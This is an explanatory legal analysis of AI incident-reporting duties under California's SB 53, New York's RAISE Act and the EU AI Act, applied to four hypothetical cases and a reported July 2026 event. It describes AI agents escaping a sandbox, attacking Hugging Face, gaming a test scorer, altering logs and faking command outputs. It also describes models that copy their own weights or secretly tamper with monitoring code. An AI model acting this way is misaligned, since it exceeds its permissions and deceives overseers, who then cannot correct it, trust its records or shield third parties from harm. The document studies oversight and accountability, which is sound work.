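# Legal reporting duties after an AI system attempts escape or sabotage

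## Caught attempts and the laws that might apply

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build AI systems to notify a public authority when certain things go wrong. The European Union's AI Act has placed this duty on the makers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53, the first American law of its kind, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. These laws mostly define incidents in terms of deaths, injuries and heavy losses. But the incidents developers have begun to find often involve a model doing something without permission that weakens their control over it, which they notice before anyone is harmed. The exact definitions in the laws determine whether the company must report such an incident, to which government, and how quickly.

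### Escape, self-exfiltration and sabotage

Developers train and test models inside computing environments with deliberate limits. The usual one is a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the model can run commands and write files but has little or no internet access. An escape attempt is any attempt by a model to leave the environment its developer set for it, whatever the motive and whether or not it succeeds. In the best-known case so far, the models escaped while looking for help with a test.

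Self-exfiltration is narrower and usually worse. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has settled on, and whoever holds a copy of them can run the model. In self-exfiltration the model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. An agent that merely reaches the internet from its sandbox still runs on the developer's machines, and the developer can switch it off. A copy of the weights on somebody else's server is beyond the reach of that switch. (If human thieves take the weights, that is an ordinary theft, and the model has exfiltrated nothing.)

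A model can commit sabotage without escaping. Sabotage means secretly damaging work, monitoring or safeguards that people trusted the model with. The secrecy distinguishes it from accidental damage. A clumsy edit that disables a monitoring script is a bug, but it looks like sabotage if the model describes the edit falsely. Telling the two apart from the logs can take days, and a reporting deadline may already be running during that time.

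The nearest official American definition comes from voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency. The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that the operator directed or that an adversary induced, for instance by hiding commands in text the model reads. The agencies single out the copying of model weights as a particular concern.

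That qualifier is useful because testers sometimes order an escape. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a researcher who asked an early Mythos model, made by Anthropic, to get out of a closed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then built itself a route to the wider internet, which apparently was not part of the exercise.

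### Why a caught attempt is awkward in law

Incident laws normally require organizations to report harm, such as an employee's injury or a leak of customer records. The harm is evidence that something happened, and it identifies the people the authority should protect. A caught attempt may leave no such evidence and no identifiable people to protect. If the barrier held, the developer has a log entry and a working safeguard, and it can claim with some justification that its system performed as designed.

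The argument for reporting a caught attempt is that it reveals something about the model. The same weights may be running in thousands of other sessions, and the next attempt may meet a weaker barrier. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, borrows from older safety fields the idea that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. The federal practices follow this reasoning. Hoefer explains that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, and that the agencies add a separate category, the control near miss, for an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. There is still some room for argument about which category applies. An agent that defeats one safeguard before the next stops it has arguably already compromised a control,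 while one that the outermost barrier stops at once may have produced only a near miss.

California and New York took a narrower approach. Both require reports of a "critical safety incident", and both define it by a closed list. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the New York list:

- unauthorised access to the model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
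- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of the model that causes death or bodily injury;
- the model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Only the deception ground can apply when nobody has been harmed. KQED's description of the Californian law omits this ground and mentions only injury, death and catastrophic harm, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, lists dangerously deceptive behaviour among the reportable events. The omission matters because the deception ground is the only basis for a legal duty to report most caught attempts in either state.

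There is a reasonable case for keeping the list of reportable incidents short. Developers run some tests specifically to see whether a model will attempt an escape, and a good test may produce dozens of attempts. A duty to report each one would overwhelm the authority and penalise the companies that test most rigorously. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports under SB 53, told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". But a short list also leaves officials uninformed. As KQED points out, nobody in Sacramento or Washington can tell how often models in development have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. The volume of reports is a strong objection to requiring developers to report every attempt, but a much weaker objection to requiring them to report attempts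 that surprised them.

### Four test cases

This section applies the three laws to four invented cases. In each, the developer discovers the event at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three laws are due to apply. The developer is large enough for both state laws to cover it in full, and the model involved is of the size they regulate. The developer also provides at least one model that the EU places in its most heavily regulated class. All three laws therefore cover the developer, but whether each also covers a model it has not released is a separate question.

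- Case A: a model tries to copy its weights to a server outside the company, and the developer's controls block the transfer.
- Case B: a model makes the same attempt and succeeds. The weights reach an outside server, and nobody is hurt.
- Case C: agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) leave their environment during a capability test and break into another company's systems.
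- Case D: a model in internal use, which the developer's own staff run inside the company, tampers with monitoring code and hides what it has done.

Case B is much more serious than case A for safety, because the developer cannot recall the copy and cannot be sure that it is the only one. The two cases are much closer under a law based on injuries, since nobody was injured in either. Case C has an outside victim, but the damage is to computers and data, and the incident began in a test. In case D nothing left the developer's systems, but evidence is a problem because the model interfered with the monitoring that would normally show the developer what it did.

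### The event behind case C

Case C is based on a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model never meant for release. They were supposed to work separately, but they communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

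Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had found unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates a security alert to 19 July, the connection to Hugging Face to 20 July, and a public statement to 21 July.

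OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Agents also altered some activity logs and faked command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes were all easy to notice. The investigators saw no successful changes to the source transcripts.

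The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events from 7 to 13 July, and the agreed scope excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation.

Those limits matter for reporting law because deadlines usually run from when a company knows enough, and that is hard to date here. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over an outage that the agents had caused, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders of that response did not know that the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A lawyer could argue for late May, 5 July, 19 July or 20 July as the date of discovery, depending on whose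 knowledge counts and how much the law requires them to know. The test cases fix the hour of discovery so that other disputes can be considered without settling this one.

A Cal OES official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a legally required report to California. OpenAI did talk to law enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson in Bloomberg coverage cited by KQED. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents of their own.

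### Who must report, to whom, and since when

Both state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million and has extra duties. The thresholds match because New York's governor, who signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that adopted California's figures. Both states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only those that involve one of its frontier models, so the duty would not cover an escape by a small experimental model at the same company.

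The EU AI Act's incident-reporting duty applies to providers of systemic-risk models, regardless of the company's revenue. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. A model can therefore be too small for the state laws but large enough for the EU's.

| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | In effect |
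|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose frontier models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of systemic-risk models | The AI Office of the European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

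Timing partly explains the silence around the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026, the RAISE Act was more than five months from taking effect. The European duties already existed, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Of the three laws, only California's was both in force and enforceable while the agents were at work.

### No general federal law

The United States has no general federal statute that requires AI developers to report incidents, and in early December 2026 none was close to passage. In October the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, nevertheless announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for it. As of 12 November he was still describing progress towards national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's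 AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The October practices from NIST and its partners include channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the government, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. Six companies have also signed an accord with the White House. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, from 3 December, cover auditors, board committees and internal controls but include no deadline for reporting an incident.

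Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act is probably the best placed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico story saying that Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is reworking the act to expand incident reporting. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which may help the bill. But *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports doubts among speakers at a Washington conference on 1 December. A Utah legislator was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and the head of a privacy group did not expect a bill to be signed within a year. An industry representative expected some movement but questioned how far it would go.

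A federal measure could also remove the state duties without putting much in their place. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists that order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts of the past year to override the states. None of the three is a statute, and at the end of November no court had yet ruled on the administration's theory. On 1 March 2027, a US developer's AI-specific reporting duties will most likely come from California and New York law, with further duties under older law on computer intrusions and data breaches if its model has entered somebody else's systems, as in case C.

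## California: when an attempt is a critical safety incident

California's duty to report depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. An event qualifies if it fits any one of four grounds, which closely match New York's list. The statute does not name the grounds, so this section calls them the weights, catastrophe, loss-of-control and deception grounds.

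Only the deception ground can apply when nobody has been harmed. Most caught attempts are therefore critical safety incidents only if the model deceived its developer, and even a very alarming attempt can involve no deception.

The model must be a frontier model in every case. Computing operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model, along with those used in the original training run.

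### The grounds that require harm

Under the weights ground, unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough. The statute does not specify who must do the copying, so the wording covers a model that copies its own weights as well as a human thief. Even a blocked attempt may meet part of the ground, because the wording covers unauthorised access even when no weights are transferred. If the weights reach a stranger's server and nobody is killed or injured, the ground does not apply, however dangerous the copy may be.

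SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, has a wider version of the weights ground that extends to "damage to, or loss of, property". That version only helps decide which employees the law protects and creates no duty to report. Still, because the drafters included the property wording in one chapter and left it out of the other, it is hard to argue that the reporting version covers property losses by implication.

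SB 53 does not define loss of control. An agent that has left its sandbox without its operators' knowledge probably qualifies, and a copy of the weights on someone else's server almost certainly does. The missing definition will rarely matter, because this ground also requires that someone be killed or injured. A realistic example would be an escaped agent that disables a hospital's computers, delaying a patient's treatment and harming the patient. The developer would have to report that even if the escape began in a test, because the act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception ground.

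### What catastrophic risk means

The catastrophe and deception grounds both depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines by the size of the possible harm and by its cause. Besides reaching the size already given (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
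- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer must contribute materially to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data can count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares cannot.

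Evading control is therefore one of only three routes to catastrophe that the legislature named. This supports the argument that an escape is reportable, because the escaped model need not also have committed something like a crime. But there must still be a foreseeable and material risk that the evasion leads to more than 50 casualties or a loss of over $1 billion. Most escapes from a sandbox would not meet that test without some evidence of what the model could do next and whether it was likely to do it.

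The catastrophe ground is narrower still, because the risk must have materialised, which most naturally means that the mass casualties or the billion-dollar loss actually happened. A looser reading would cover harm of any size once a model has evaded control in circumstances that made a catastrophe foreseeable. The argument for that reading is not strong, because the definition refers to a risk of the large harm, so the large harm is what would have to materialise.

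### The deception ground, element by element

The statute first requires a model that "uses deceptive techniques", which it does not define. Falsifying a log entry is an easy example, as is giving a false description of an edit to monitoring code. A model that breaks through a barrier openly, for example by sending its weights out over a connection that the company logs, has defied its developer without deceiving it. The purpose of the deception must also be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Because the wording is about purpose, a deception that fails can probably still count, including one that the developer catches. The developer also has to judge why the model acted as it did, and an engineer who thinks that a misleading log entry was an ordinary error has a respectable reason not to report it.

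This ground covers only deception aimed at the developer, so lying to a customer or tricking another company's login system does not count. Much of a developer's monitoring is automated, and the statute does not settle whether fooling a program counts the same as fooling a person. It would be odd if it didn't, since the program monitors the model on the developer's behalf.

The deception must also happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion keeps the law from discouraging tests of whether a model will lie to its overseers, but it is unclear how much "this behavior" covers. If it means only what the sentence has just described, deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, then the exclusion does not cover a deception that turns up during a test of something else, such as hacking skill or the ability to run a long software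 project. A developer would prefer a broader reading, under which the exclusion covers any rule-breaking that follows when a test invites a model to break rules. Under either reading, the best evidence of what a test was designed to elicit is likely to be the test plan, which the developer writes itself. This creates an unfortunate incentive to describe the aims of tests very generally, since a company that does so has a better chance of using the exclusion than one that describes them precisely.

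The last element is that the model acts "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not specify what the increase is measured against. The most workable baseline is the developer's own previous assessment, since large frontier developers must already publish how they judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The word "demonstrates" suggests that the episode only has to be evidence of the danger, not its cause. A clumsy lie by a model that can do little damage is poor evidence. The evidence is much better if the lie is skilful and sustained and the model can carry out cyberattacks, even if staff discovered the lie in time.

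This element requires more judgement than the others, and the company that would have to report makes that judgement first. Two developers could read the same logs and reach different conclusions in good faith.

### The four cases

Nobody has been hurt in any of the four test cases, and there is no sign of losses near $1 billion. The harm-based grounds therefore do not apply, except possibly in case B.

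| Case | Element that decides it | Report due in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A: blocked copying of weights | Deceptive technique | No, unless the model disguised the attempt |
| B: successful copying of weights | Deceptive technique | Probably not, unless the model disguised the transfer |
| C: agents break into another company during a test | Deception aimed at the developer; then the evaluation exclusion | No, unless the agents also deceived their own developer |
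| D: hidden tampering with monitoring code | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably yes |

The facts of case A don't show that the model deceived anyone. The answer could change if the model had packed the weights into a file labelled as routine logs, because that would be a deceptive technique aimed at the developer's monitoring. It would not matter much that the block worked. The developer would then have to decide whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. There would be a fairly good case that it did, since the model tried both to get its weights out and to hide the attempt.

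Case B has the same legal difficulty and a far worse outcome. The model has plainly evaded control, and a copy that nobody can switch off is strong evidence of increased risk. But the deception ground fails at its first element if the model used no deception, and the weights and loss-of-control grounds fail if nobody was injured. If the copy later injures somebody, the developer will have to report once it discovers the injury. Until then, SB 53 probably lets the company decide whether to report.

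There is an untested argument for reporting case B anyway. The act counts intangible property, and a frontier model's weights may well be worth more than $1 billion. If a model evades control and puts them on an outsider's server, a lawyer could argue that the developer has lost property on that scale in a single incident, and that a catastrophic risk has therefore materialised. The obvious reply is that the developer still has its own copy and has lost only exclusivity. Much of that loss would show up in the value of the company's shares, which the act disregards. The argument probably fails, but a cautious general counsel would want to consider it before the deadline.

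This ground requires the agents to have deceived their own developer. The short description of Case C leaves out whether they did, for example by falsifying records that the developer's staff relied on. Case C will usually involve deceiving the other company, since breaking into a company often means presenting somebody else's credentials, but that doesn't meet the requirement. If the agents also deceived their developer, the evaluation exclusion becomes relevant, because the escape happened in a capability test.

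Case D comes closest to the statute's wording. The model tampered with monitoring code and hid what it had done, the developer was the target, and the model was working inside the company rather than being tested for honesty. The legislature clearly expected incidents of this kind, since the official report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The remaining element is catastrophic risk. If a model switches off a slow monitor to finish a job and leaves a misleading comment in the code, that may show little about the risk. But if the same model can reach the company's training systems or security tools, the tampering suggests that people may no longer be able to see what it does with that access. A developer in that position should assume that it has to report.

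### How the state read the law in August 2026

Officials have so far applied these rules to only one real event, the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test. Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on 10 August, scheduled for two hours in the California Assembly's agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes how lawmakers questioned representatives of the two companies.

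Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports his conclusion but not his reasons. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Snow was almost certainly right on the harm-based grounds. The attack had a victim, but nobody has reported an injury or a loss anywhere near a billion dollars. The deception ground is harder. The law's exclusion for testing applies only to this ground, and it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED itself reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company. So KQED had gone too far in July when it offered the explanation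 that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Another reason not to treat Snow's remark as conclusive is that he spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about altered logs and faked command outputs. Those findings bear directly on the deception ground, and the public account behind the July discussion included nothing like them. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident reportable, which is true but does not address the falsified records.

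### Whether the July attack was reportable

No court appears to have interpreted the definition, so the question is still open to argument.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, the agents explored ways to change or hide records of their actions, including techniques that made it look as if they had run different commands. The records belonged to OpenAI, and its staff would rely on them to find out what the agents had done. This looks like a deceptive technique against the developer, which is an argument for filing a report. The agents had also defeated a control by coordinating through their message board.

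The exclusion does not clearly protect OpenAI, for the reason already given. As for risk, about 700 agents had taken part in an unsupervised cyberattack on a real company, and the statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of three causes of catastrophe. A court would also have to consider the act's instruction that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". According to the legislature's findings, one of those purposes is to let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public, and this attack is a strong example of such capabilities.

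OpenAI would have good answers. The investigators described the faked outputs as small in scale and easy to notice, and saw no successful changes to the source transcripts. The agents focused mainly on the automatic scorer, and a program that marks a test is arguably neither a control nor monitoring. One could reply that a developer uses such scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that corrupts them does weaken its oversight. OpenAI could also point out that covering one's tracks is part of hacking, and that it had turned off safeguards to see how far the models would go. On this view, the test invited some concealment, even if nobody wanted the agents to hide anything from OpenAI.

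The risk element gives OpenAI its best defence. An attack can be serious without showing a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. MeriTalk reports that the agents also got into accounts on four other public services, where OpenAI found no evidence of wider effects. The legislature's findings are mixed. One describes incident reporting as a way to monitor effects after deployment, which could help OpenAI because most of the agents ran on a model it never meant to release.

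Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, wrote that OpenAI's internal model was involved in 95% of the attack activity and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. The deception ground applies only to frontier models. The internal model's deceptions would not count if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but so little compute would be surprising for a system described as more capable than OpenAI's released models.

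Most interested parties have since acted as though the law did not cover the attack. OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) repeats Politico's conclusion that the July attack fell outside the existing rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack.

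This evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI benefits from the reading under which it missed no deadline. CalMatters describes the present law as covering only deaths, injuries and materialised catastrophes, which omits the deception ground, as KQED also did. One recital in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the order Newsom signed, refers to AI agents working "to defeat security protocols" that their developers had set up. That is quite close to subverting a developer's controls, although the order does not state that the agents used deception.

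On balance, the fact that the attack began in a test is a poor reason for treating it as not reportable. A much better reason is that the risk element may not have been met, but that depends on how capable the internal model was and how far its deceptions could have gone, which outsiders cannot yet judge. If the same facts arose again, a developer would be taking a real legal risk by relying on Snow's remark. SB 53 places the duty to report on the developer and lets Cal OES make regulations only about equivalent federal rules. A court might give the agency's opinion some weight but would not have to follow it.

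### The deadlines

Section 22757.13 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the developer discovers a test case on 1 March 2027, the last day to report it is 16 March. If the July attack had qualified, and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July 2026, when it made the connection to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, six days before the hearing.

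The date of discovery is harder to determine on the deception ground, because a developer can discover an event before it understands that the event was deceptive. If the July attack was reportable because of the falsified records, the 15 days might run from the day OpenAI found those records. The outside investigators did not establish when OpenAI learned of the agents' unauthorised behaviour. If OpenAI first learned of the falsification when the findings came out on 26 August, the deadline would have been 10 September.

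A developer might go further and argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until it has finished assessing the risk. SB 53 sets no time limit for that assessment, so on this reading a slow investigation could postpone the deadline indefinitely. A court asked to construe the act liberally would probably reject the argument. The safer course in case D is to count from 09:00 on 1 March, when the developer found the tampering, and to file even if the assessment is unfinished.

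A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the test cases, that deadline is 09:00 on 2 March. The authority can be a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction and need not be Cal OES. The statute does not make clear whether telling the police also satisfies the 15-day duty. The official report is short, so a developer has little reason to skip it.

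The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and the harm-based grounds require harm that has already happened. Suppose that in case B the developer learns that the escaped copy is preparing to attack a hospital, but nobody has been injured yet. Unless the model deceived its developer, no ground applies, and SB 53 does not require the developer to warn anyone. An emergency rule ought to cover the hours before the first injury, even though most companies would presumably call the police anyway and other laws might require it.

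### What goes into a report, and who sees it

The form that section 22757.13 prescribes has four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could fit all of this on one page. In case D, it would give the day of the tampering as the date, if it can establish it, and set out the elements of the deception ground as its reasons. The statute does not require the developer to attach logs or explain what it has done to prevent a repetition. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Cal OES must review the reports it receives, but the act gives it no express power to demand documents or question staff. If it receives a thin report about a model that conceals its actions, it will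 therefore depend a good deal on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

Developers and members of the public can both report suspected critical safety incidents through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. In case C, the company whose systems the agents entered could file a report, although it may not know for some time whose agents they were. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold.

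The act exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one by request. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Because the reports are confidential and few events qualify, an outsider cannot tell whether a company had nothing to report or failed to report, which explains some of Bauer-Kahan's frustration in August.

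The exemption may also not cover reports that developers file out of caution. It protects "a report of a critical safety incident" submitted under section 22757.13. If a company reports case A as a precaution and the event turns out not to meet the definition, a newspaper could argue that the exemption never applied. Other exemptions might still protect the document, but a law meant to encourage developers to report doubtful cases should make clear whether this exemption covers them.

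From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report should give some idea whether any developer filed in 2026. It will reveal less about what happened, and with so few frontier developers, an entry detailed enough to be useful may be hard to keep anonymous. How California should sort the incident information it receives is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks. The Assembly has begun its own review of how SB 53 is working, with a hearing on 27 October, according to Speaker of the Assembly Robert Rivas' *Speaker Rivas Expands First-in-Nation Outcomes Review Oversight Program, Releases Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). Lawmakers there questioned executives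 about cases in which their companies had lost control of agents (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

Developers may eventually be able to satisfy California by following a federal standard instead. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated document then complies with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets that document's standards. The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary guidance, but if Cal OES designated them, a developer that opted in and then ignored them would be breaking California law. Those practices also cover control incidents that harm nobody, so a developer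 that opted in could take on a wider reporting duty than California's own.

### Penalties

Section 22757.15 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to report an incident, but only against "a large frontier developer". The duty to report covers every frontier developer. A company that has trained a frontier model but has annual revenue of $500 million or less, counting its affiliates, must therefore report incidents but faces no penalty under this section if it does not. SB 53 itself gives the state no other way to pursue such a company, though it preserves remedies under other laws, which may provide one.

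The maximum penalty for one violation is small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that can incur it. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit would probably hurt the company more. But one event could lead to several violations. A large developer is also liable if it breaks its own published safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company that fails to report case D and then assures the public that its models have never undermined its monitoring might be penalized for the statement as well as for the failure to report, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

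Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so Cal OES and companies attacked by an escaped agent cannot. Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the July attack, so his office could be the first to test Snow's reading of the law.

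## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York defines a critical safety incident as California does, but gives developers three days rather than fifteen to report one. The three days can also start before the developer is sure that an incident has happened. For a developer subject to both laws, New York's deadline will therefore usually come first.

Many descriptions of the act are out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. The amendment, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, so summaries of the 2025 bill are no longer reliable on what a developer must report.

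### The definition compared with California's

The new article repeats California's four grounds almost word for word. The deception ground keeps the exclusion for evaluations and still requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. They also treat intangible property and share prices alike.

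The Wiley Rein summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, misleadingly adds a condition to the definition of catastrophic risk, so that a model's evading control counts only if it does so in a way that demonstrates materially increased risk. In the enacted text, that condition applies only to the deception ground.

New York left out California's instruction to construe the act liberally. That could matter in a close case, although the legislature called timely reporting "essential" in its findings, and a court could rely on them to reach much the same result.

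The definition does not change the result in any of the four test cases. Case D (hidden tampering with monitoring code) is still probably reportable. Cases A and B (the blocked and successful copying of weights) still depend on whether the model disguised what it was doing, and case C (the break-in during a test) still depends on whether the agents deceived their own developer. However, a case is not reportable in New York if the model has no connection with the state.

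### The link to New York

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". This test applies to each model separately, so a developer based in San Francisco can be subject to the act for one model and not for another. SB 53 has no comparable wording limiting it to California, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

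A model on sale to customers in New York easily meets the act's requirement for a connection to the state. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. An unreleased model needs some other connection. If researchers in a Manhattan office helped to train it, the developer has probably developed it partly in New York. If New York staff merely use a model that runs on servers in another state, it is less clear whether the act applies, because it does not define "operating".

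This could change the result in case D. If the developer built the model in California and runs it only there, for local staff, it probably has to report the tampering to California but not to New York. An escape might also create a new connection to New York. In case B, a copy of the weights running on a server in Albany would be operating in New York, though an idle file on the same server arguably would not. In case C, the victim might be a New York company, but the developer could argue that its agents were running elsewhere and only their commands reached the state.

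### Who has to report

Published summaries of the RAISE Act differ on whether smaller companies must report incidents. *New York RAISE Act*, from the payments news site The Paypers, describes the law as applying to large frontier developers. The law firm Davis Polk and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* both treat incident reporting as a duty of frontier developers generally.

The text supports the wider reading. Section 1422 requires "a frontier developer" to report, while the sections on safety frameworks and registration specify "a large frontier developer". The drafters could have limited the reporting duty in the same way but did not. The confusion probably comes from the penalties, which apply only to large developers. The RAISE Act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic AI research, an exemption SB 53 does not have.

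### What starts the 72 hours

A developer's 72-hour reporting period starts upon a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The developer decides when to make a determination, and a cautious legal department could delay it until an investigation ends. The developer has much less control over the reasonable-belief trigger, which depends on the facts the company has learned. That trigger applies if a reasonable person with the same facts would believe an incident had occurred, even if the company's engineers have not reached that conclusion.

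The earlier of the two starting points almost certainly governs, though a developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose between them. Under that reading, every developer would choose the later one, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect. National Law Review similarly warns companies not to assume that they can always wait for final confirmation.

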